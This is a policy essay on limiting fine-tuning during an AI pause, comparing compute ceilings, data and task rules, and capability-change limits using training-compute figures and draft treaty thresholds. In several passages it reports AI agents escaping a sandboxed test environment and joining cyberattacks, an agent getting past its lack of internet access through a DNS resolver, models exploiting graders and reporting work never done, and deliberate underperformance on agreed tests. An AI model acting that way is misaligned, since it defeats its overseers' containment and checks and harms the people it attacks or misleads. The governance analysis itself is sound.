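# Compute caps versus capability-change limits for fine-tuning during an AI pause

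## What fine-tuning a pause might permit, and three ways to limit it

In AI policy, a pause is a binding or voluntary halt to training AI models beyond a stated limit. It usually targets frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, which only a few companies have the money and chips to build. Few proposals would stop all training. Developers keep changing models after release, so whoever drafts a pause also has to decide how much further training of existing models to allow. In the broad sense that matters for such a rule, fine-tuning is any training of an existing model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. AI companies often call this post-training.

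### How developers train a model

A language model starts as a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), and an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict text. The result, called the base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests.

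Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer, written by a person or another model, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like these. A few thousand good examples can make a base model much more usable as an assistant.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes it as trial and error with rewards for the desired outcome. Each attempt, called a rollout, may be a few lines of algebra or several hours of work with a code editor and a browser. Scoring is often automated, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote. The developer can then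 continue training for as long as it has tasks and chips, and the model can find methods that no one showed it.

Developers and regulators measure a training run by its compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, an amount of work, from FLOPS, operations per second, which is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. A rule needs to keep the two separate. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usual for training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A thousand of them therefore do about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP in a day and would need some 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 about 30 models had passed that level, according to an estimate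 in the *Summary* of a draft international agreement against superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an AI pause.

### Why a pause leaves room for fine-tuning

Some of the room for fine-tuning during a pause is a by-product of how proposals are drafted. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for instance, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training runs above a compute threshold, so any fine-tuning run below the threshold could go ahead. MIRI considered post-training separately, and its draft sets a lower limit for it than for training in general.

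A pause might also permit fine-tuning deliberately, most obviously so that developers can repair their models. Users find faults in a model after its release, such as a prompt that gets it to explain how to make a weapon, or a habit of reporting work it never did. Filters around the model can catch some of this, but the usual fix is more training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) includes among its safety plans training models to be more honest about their own actions and limits, and reducing their tendency to exploit weaknesses in the graders that score them, both of which are fine-tuning. A pause that forbade fine-tuning would stop developers from doing the work for which many of its supporters want the extra time.

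A bill before the US Congress implies the same need without naming it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. Their summary of the bill has no rule on fine-tuning, but the regulator would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove a capability from a model without training it further. Their definition of superintelligence also includes any system that "can easily be modified" to match people across a broad range of tasks, so the legal status of an existing model could depend on what somebody might turn it into with a modest amount of extra training.

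Several developers publish their models' weights (the finished parameters) for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it on rented chips or, for a smaller model, on a single machine at home. A total ban on fine-tuning would bind the companies that a regulator can see but do little about everyone else. MIRI, which is about as strict as anyone in this debate, chose its thresholds to exclude most household and personal use. Its draft would also let the international body overseeing the agreement authorise specialised runs for narrow safety or medical purposes.

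These are good reasons to permit some fine-tuning, but much weaker reasons to permit large RL runs. The most prominent company in the field stopped such runs in 2026.

### What the 2026 slowdowns stopped and left running

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke out of a walled-off test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI first halted training in late July, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 18 August, OpenAI said publicly that it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. OpenAI was also worried about Astra, an upcoming model that showed early signs of reaching the "Critical" cybersecurity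 level in the company's own risk framework.

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study model behaviour and test its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) work first. OpenAI therefore in effect prioritised some work by purpose, although it didn't present this as a rule about fine-tuning.

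Anthropic, its main rival, took a different position that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

OpenAI's second halt was broader. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could query a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Five days later OpenAI announced that it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences with further attacks. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety lead, wrote that "all inference" (running models, as opposed to training them) had also stopped for the most capable models. ChatGPT and the public programming interface stayed up, according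 to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also says that OpenAI would abandon the training run in question and start a new one with more alignment training. If so, OpenAI responded to a failure in fine-tuning with more fine-tuning. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company would resume frontier training behind stronger defences.

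Anthropic's slowdown came in November and touched the other end of the process. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported it on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the second part of an essay on pacing AI. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the paragraph that matters. Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of the model's alignment. No incident lay behind the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The paragraph is about pretraining alone, and leaves open whether Anthropic kept fine-tuning the models it had. (Qianlong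 had reported in September that Anthropic froze some RL environments and paused non-essential training after incidents of its own, but without naming a source.)

OpenAI stopped large-scale fine-tuning because its models had tools, network access and an incentive to cheat during those runs. Anthropic instead delayed the start of a new base model. A pause that covered only pretraining would not have stopped OpenAI's dangerous runs.

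Neither company published a limit that an outsider could have applied. OpenAI's August statement has no FLOP figure for "smaller-scale" training, no list of permitted tasks and no score that the smaller runs had to stay under, which is understandable for a decision about its own work. Amodei wants to slow AI development but not to pause it in the strict sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". His earlier piece, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, aimed to slow the pace at which companies improve their models' capabilities. Delaying pretraining serves that aim only if the company doesn't make up the difference by fine-tuning the models it already has, so a written limit has to prevent that.

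### Three kinds of limit

A rule can restrict what goes into fine-tuning, or it can restrict what comes out. A compute ceiling works on the input in its crudest form, as a maximum number of FLOP. An example:

> *During the pause, no developer may spend more than 10²³ FLOP in total on fine-tuning any one model.*

MIRI's draft has a limit of this size for post-training. The drafter can also set the ceiling as a fraction of the compute used to train the base model. For a base model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1% ceiling would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

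Data, method and task limits also work on the input, but by kind instead of quantity. They govern what a model may learn from, by which techniques and for what purpose:

> *A developer may fine-tune a released model only to correct unsafe or dishonest behaviour, and only by supervised fine-tuning on examples that it has filed with the regulator. Reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics or AI research is forbidden.*

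A capability-change limit ignores the input and looks at the result. The regulator fixes one version of the model at the start of the pause, the frozen baseline, and compares every later version with it on agreed tests. Because scores wobble for reasons unrelated to ability, the rule needs a tolerance, the largest rise that still counts as no rise:

> *No fine-tuned version may score more than two percentage points above the frozen baseline on any of the ten agreed tests.*

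If the baseline solves 61% of the problems on one of these tests, a new version that solves 62.5% is legal and one that solves 64% is not, whether the developer used 10²⁰ or 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune it.

### Five tests for any limit

*Does the limit catch real gains in capability?* That is its purpose, but each kind of limit can miss some gains. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²² FLOP to train a model by rewarding correct programs. The example ceiling above allows this, however much better the model gets at programming. The example capability rule would catch the improvement only if programming is among the ten tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues raise a related objection to triggering a pause with tests for dangerous capabilities, which cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of. They prefer a compute trigger, though they concede that compute is an indirect proxy for risk, and would use broad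 capability tests to adjust the threshold over time.

*Does it spare harmless work?* Suppose a second developer uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to teach a model to refuse requests for malware, with many rollouts because attackers try many approaches. The ceiling forbids this run but allows the programming run, which is the opposite of what a drafter would want. Raising the ceiling to allow the safety work would also allow larger programming runs. Limits on data and tasks can in principle allow one and forbid the other, but they depend on someone's judgement of what counts as harmless, and the skill of recognising malware is fairly close to the skill of writing it.

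The limits differ in how well a developer can know before a run starts that it will comply. With a compute ceiling it more or less can, because it can multiply chips, speed and hours, and stop the run when it reaches the limit. A regulator can read a set of supervised examples in advance, but for RL it can read only the tasks and scoring rules, because the rollouts don't exist until the run is under way. A capability-change limit is the worst in this respect, since the developer learns the score only after training at least part of the way and may then have to discard the work. The delay is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, since the agent that got out in September did so during training and evaluation, before there was a finished product for anyone to approve. MIRI's draft deals with timing by requiring a report with code, data and estimated FLOP for any run above its monitoring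 threshold, then approval from both US and Chinese inspectors on site, followed by periodic checks with the power to stop the run.

*Can an outsider check it?* Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the problem to tax. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors check the books afterwards. Without auditors, dishonest people cheat in private. To check a compute ceiling, an auditor needs records of chip use. To check a data limit, the auditor needs to read the training data, which companies guard closely, so MIRI proposes that inspectors read it in person inside the secure facility. To check a capability-change limit, the auditor needs the model itself, or at least a trustworthy way to run it. In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving evaluators employee-like access inside AI companies, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. Such access would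 help with all three limits. In the 2026 slowdowns, the public mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what had stopped. During OpenAI's second halt, Kahn reported that the research firm Transluce had found signs of another possible attack by an OpenAI agent, on a cryptocurrency exchange, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about it.

*How easily can a developer avoid it?* Developers can get around any rule, so what matters is how much money, time and quality they lose by doing so. If a ceiling applies to each run, a developer can split one large run into five small ones and lose almost nothing, which is why the example counts the total per model. If a rule bans a method by name, a similar method may work as well. A developer under a capability-change limit has a motive to make its model do badly on the agreed tests while keeping the ability for later. A compute ceiling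 can also weaken while every developer obeys it. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a ceiling that is tight on the first day of a pause may be loose two years later.

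## How much capability fine-tuning adds and what it costs in compute

How strict these limits must be depends on how much a developer can improve a model without pretraining a new one. Outsiders had little data on this until 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and compared loss with capability for both companies.

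Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text. A developer calculates it by running the model on text it has not seen and averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity (e to the power of the loss) of 2. The measure does not depend on RL, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. So if two models have the same loss and one is far more capable, most of the difference probably comes from what the developer did after pretraining.

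### Equal loss, unequal models

The fullest account of Kaplan's figures is 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
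| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies' losses can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are within 0.002 of one another on loss but span 22 points on the index. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3, both early reasoning models, with RL to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to RL. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its public version of the index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Twenty-two points is roughly a year and a half of progress at the faster pace,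 though the conversion is loose because Anthropic's version of the index differs somewhat from Epoch's.

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI scaled up pretraining instead. The model used about ten times as much pretraining as its predecessors, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), and its loss was clearly lower. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 points below o3.

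Anthropic's three Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a gain of 10.5 points at the same loss. The effect continued after the first reasoning models. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, both from 2026, the index rose 4.7 points while loss barely changed. It rose another 4.8 points with Fable 5.2, but that model also had a much better base model.

For someone drafting a pause, a longer stretch of OpenAI's data matters more than any of these pairs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This period is about the closest precedent for a pause on better base models with no limit on fine-tuning, and capabilities still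 advanced substantially. The parallel isn't exact, because OpenAI did pretrain new base models in that period, and a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted the loss comparison.

Base models have since started to improve again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. A pause on pretraining would therefore stop more progress today than it would have in 2024, but progress from fine-tuning would still continue.

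### What the index measures and what the comparison leaves out

Anthropic's index is a version of Epoch AI's. A reference page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes the method, item response theory, which testing organisations also use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets an ability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is

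score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a program looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. A model doesn't have to take every test, and a new, harder benchmark can join the scale when the old ones become too easy. Anthropic includes its own internal benchmarks as well as public ones.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 21% for GPT-4o, 56% for o1 and 71% for o3. On a much easier benchmark, all three would score close to 100%, and the 22-point capability gap between GPT-4o and o3 would hardly show.

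The 22-point gain is also uneven across skills. The three measures in which Epoch AI found an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL is easy to apply because a computer can check the answer. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data and could have missed one. How far training on one kind of task carries over to others matters for limits on tasks.

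A bigger difficulty is that the later models also use more compute when they answer. GPT-4o replies almost immediately, while o3 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. Some of the gain therefore comes from compute that is used again for every question, and Kaplan's pairs cannot show how much. Giving GPT-4o the same number of tokens wouldn't close the gap either, because a model has to be able to use them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested in December that models differ in this ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offers this as a possible reason why the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend in 2026 and the capability indexes did not. This is a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less than its usual reports. If it is right, part of what fine-tuning adds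 is the ability to turn thinking time into correct answers.

There are two smaller caveats. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, so two base models that predict this code equally well could still differ in other areas, such as biology. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one, so comparisons between the two companies' models are less reliable than comparisons among one company's models.

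None of this changes the main finding much. Developers started with base models that looked about equally good and produced finished models a generation apart. But the table doesn't include compute figures, which are needed to set a cap.

### What DeepSeek spent

The best public accounts come from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining the V3 model took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. All of V3's post-training took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the pretraining total.

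R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3's base model, took more compute. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The researchers first trained R1-Zero by RL alone, without showing it any worked solutions. They rewarded it mainly for correct answers to problems that a program could check. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, training R1 took another 41,000, and preparing examples for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000.

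The total of 147,000 hours is 5.5% of V3's pretraining. Excluding R1-Zero as an experiment lowers the figure to 1.7%, but DeepSeek used R1-Zero's output to help train R1.

The December 2025 paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining and describes the model as comparable to GPT-5. DeepSeek's post-training spending, relative to pretraining, had grown about fiftyfold in a year.

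These hours can be converted to FLOP using the usual approximation that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ per GPU-hour. At that rate, the R1 work took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because chips do fewer useful operations per second when generating rollouts than during pretraining, so 10²³ is a reasonable round estimate. By the same method, the V3.2 budget is at least 3 × 10²³ FLOP if its percentage refers to a pretraining run the size of V3's.

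### A thousand examples

Fine-tuning can sometimes produce a large gain in capability with very little compute. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, which they selected from 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Each question came with a chain of reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning and took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

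That is about 7 GPU-hours. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, as assumed before, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. By the six-operations rule, pretraining the Qwen model took around 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 350,000 times as much.

The original model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems and the fine-tuned one solved 15. When the researchers made the fine-tuned model think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, it solved 17. The experiment therefore shows a gain from training and a smaller one from extra thinking, although the 15 already includes some extra thinking, since the training examples had taught the model to reason at length. With only 30 problems, the gain of two could easily be luck, but the gain of seven probably isn't, particularly as the model also improved on two other benchmarks.

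Fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as much compute as fine-tuning on the selected subset, but the two models did about equally well. In this experiment, the choice of examples mattered far more than the amount of compute.

This result may not generalise, for two reasons. First, Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model on a great deal of mathematics, and s1's fine-tuning seems mostly to have taught it to use what it knew. Second, the examples came from a stronger model, which makes this distillation, and the 10¹⁹ FLOP excludes all the compute Google used on that model. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, but one whose model is already the best has no stronger model to copy and has to find better behaviour by trial and error, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

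### Expressing the gain as compute

Researchers knew before reasoning models existed that small amounts of further training can stand in for large amounts of pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. An improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would. They applied this to published techniques including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning on selected data. Most had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Those results come from models that are now several generations old, but the unit is still the natural one for comparing a fine-tuning run with a pretraining run.

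Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning models. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. This compute-equivalent gain of about 10 is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

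Percentages are an awkward measure in this illustration because the developer spends the same $2 million in both cases, which is 1% of the larger pretraining budget but 10% of the smaller one.

### The share at the frontier

The evidence for the leading American companies is more limited. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand reasoning training tenfold every four months, a rate it thought they couldn't sustain for much more than a year. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing RL compute about equal to pretraining compute, so at least one company seems to have reached 100%.

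The 2026 disclosures give total training compute without showing how much of it was RL. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, revealed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, many of them far less. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan says RL, experiments and synthetic data still need enormous amounts of compute, even though the total for a single run is no longer a good guide to how capable the model is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes the allocation of compute one of three things the company measures for the public, so a regulator could reasonably ask how much goes to RL.

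### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

If RL adds so much capability for so little compute, a developer might try to make up for a halt in pretraining by doing more and more RL. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (October 2025) that this would soon take a very large amount of compute.

The first part of the argument is that RL provides far less information per token than pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that even late in training, when the model can predict most of the text, it still learns from about 3 bits per token. In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model learns only from the result at the end of each rollout. That result provides at most 1 bit, when the model succeeds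 half the time, and 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, typical of the first reasoning models, this is at most 0.0001 bits per token. For a software task with a million tokens, it is at most a millionth of a bit per token.

The second part comes from the charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3. On AIME problems, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take a ten-thousandfold increase. This is consistent with o3's chart, where the score rose from 26% to 88% over an increase of that size. Ord combined these results with estimates of how much pretraining compute answering compute can replace. He concluded that developers would need about a million times more RL compute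 to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken a hundred times more pretraining compute.

On this account, most of the benefit of the first reasoning models came from longer answers. RL gave a modest boost at a fixed answer length, and a much larger one by enabling the model to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. The developer does the training once, but the longer answers take extra compute every time the model runs.

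RL looked like a bargain all the same, because it started from almost nothing. Suppose each tenfold increase buys the same gain, about 16 percentage points on these charts:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining alone = 1) | Extra cost of the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9 |

Ord concluded that developers had nearly used up the gains that take little compute. For someone setting a compute ceiling, the early rows of the same table matter most. Going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute takes less than a tenth of a pretraining run and adds as much capability as going from 100% to 1,000%, which takes nine runs. A 10% ceiling would allow the steps that need little compute and mainly forbid those that developers were going to find hard to afford.

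### How well the argument has held up

Ord concedes several weak points in the information argument. It gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn, and either method may fall well short of its limit. Developers can also award partial marks, which carry more than 1 bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Learning whether a program works is more valuable than learning the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards, which is much of what pretraining teaches. Ord attributes RL's success to teaching narrow skills in depth, with less spillover into untested areas. Epoch AI's finding that the acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming is consistent with that explanation.

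The exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute is more open to dispute. On Ord's figures, tripling RL is worth multiplying pretraining by about 1.4, the cube root of three. Epoch AI had written a few weeks earlier that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Kaplan's figures allow a crude check. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o and scored 10 index points higher, assuming that GPT-4o's base model took about as much compute as GPT-4's. By Ord's estimate, o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and it scored 6.5 points higher. Judging by the GPT-4.5 gain, o3 should have gained about 3 points at Ord's rate and at least 10 at Epoch AI's. Two pairs of models can't settle the question, especially since the models in each pair surely differed in other ways, but they suggest that increasing RL compute helped more than Ord thought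 and less than Epoch AI did.

Events since October 2025 can be read either way. OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly again in early 2026, as one would expect if companies found RL getting expensive and went back to pretraining. But Anthropic's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI had a similar doubling in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and asks whether Anthropic's was the same speedup arriving later. The more popular explanation is that coding agents now help to develop AI. If nostalgebraist is right, a company that comes late to large-scale RL can still expect a big one-off gain, and it would lose more under the same ceiling than a rival that has already had that gain.

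Ord's slopes also come from one company's methods at one time. Kaplan says better algorithms account for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. A developer under a compute cap will look for better algorithms first, and a curve drawn in 2024 doesn't reflect them.

### From 10¹⁹ to 10²⁶ FLOP

The top of the range can only be estimated. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumes in its reports, this would buy 250 million GPU-hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. If half of those hours went to RL, as xAI's chart implies, and the chips were less efficient during RL, the RL took on the order of 10²⁶ FLOP.

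| Training | Fine-tuning compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | about 10¹⁹ | 0.0003% | AIME 2024: 27% to 50% |
| R1-Zero and R1 | about 10²³ | 5.5% (GPU-hours) | R1-Zero on AIME 2024: 16% to over 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | at least 3 × 10²³ | over 10% | comparable to GPT-5, by DeepSeek's account |
| Grok 4 | about 10²⁶ | about 100% | xAI's leading model in July 2025 |

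Large gains have thus come from runs that differ ten-million-fold in size. The hypothetical malware-refusal training described earlier, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, would use as much compute as 20,000 runs like s1, so a compute cap that allows it would also allow a run like s1. R1 is the more relevant case for a frontier model that has no better model to learn from, and its large gains began at a few per cent of pretraining compute or less.

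## Setting the compute ceiling as a fraction or a fixed number

A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP can nearly double a model's score on a mathematics exam, which is a reason to limit capability rather than compute. Many of the people who propose compute limits would prefer that too. They settle for compute because, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, "we can only know the capabilities of an AI after it is trained". By then, a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP in advance, so it is unlikely to cross a compute limit by accident, and outsiders who monitor the chips can verify the total.

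Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that this kind of limit is hard to cheat, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted. But they recommend compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would leave fine-tuning out of the count because the known laws relating compute to performance cover only pretraining, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that measuring it each time would be impractical.

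The point about size is out of date, now that DeepSeek has used more than 10% and xAI about 100%. The point about scaling laws still holds, and it weakens the case for a ceiling on fine-tuning. MIRI itself lists the uncertain effect of post-training compute among the weaknesses of FLOP thresholds. With a ceiling, a regulator knows in advance how much compute a developer can use, but not how much the model will improve. A ceiling works best against large-scale RL, which needs a lot of compute, and hardly at all against distillation from a thousand good examples.

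### MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's full proposal, a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training, even if the developer resumed pretraining. Without that definition, a company could train its best existing base model on more text and claim the tenfold higher limit.

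The lower limit exists because of models that have already been trained. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their developers had released the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think it is feasible to prevent large modifications. If the general limit applied to existing models too, a developer could add 10²⁴ FLOP of training to a model already trained with fifty times as much, and get a far better model than anyone could legally train from scratch.

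This explains why the limit should be lower for old models than for new ones, but not why it should be 10²³ in particular. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. At the prices and chip speeds assumed earlier, 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000. That much compute is also close to the estimated total for the fine-tuning behind DeepSeek's R1, so the limit would not rule out gains as large as R1's on a model that has had little RL.

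MIRI's general argument for caution also works less well for fine-tuning. Because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, MIRI recommends keeping AI below today's frontier. The 10²⁴ limit is meant to keep new models below it, since it is about a third of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A limit on fine-tuning can't keep the best existing model below the frontier, because that model is already there and any improvement moves it further. The 10²³ limit therefore controls how far past the frontier a developer may go, and nobody has measured how far that is.

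The text has two flaws that would need fixing before anyone borrows it. First, the limits apply to each run, with no limit on the total per model. Inspectors would see a series of runs above 10²² FLOP because they must approve each one, but a developer could do a hundred runs just below 10²² without approval and use nearly 10²⁴ in total. Second, the clause exempting safety evaluations, medical technology and similar work refers to the 10²⁴ and 10²² limits but not to the post-training limit, so it is unclear whether a big safety repair, such as the malware-refusal training of 2 × 10²³ FLOP described earlier, could qualify. *Article IV*, another version of the same text on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a MIRI book, has the same gap and requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council for any exemption.

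### What other proposed treaties would allow

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them are mainly about verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four are MIRI's, the "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*:

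| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Requires a licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Separate rule for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | 10²² | banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none |
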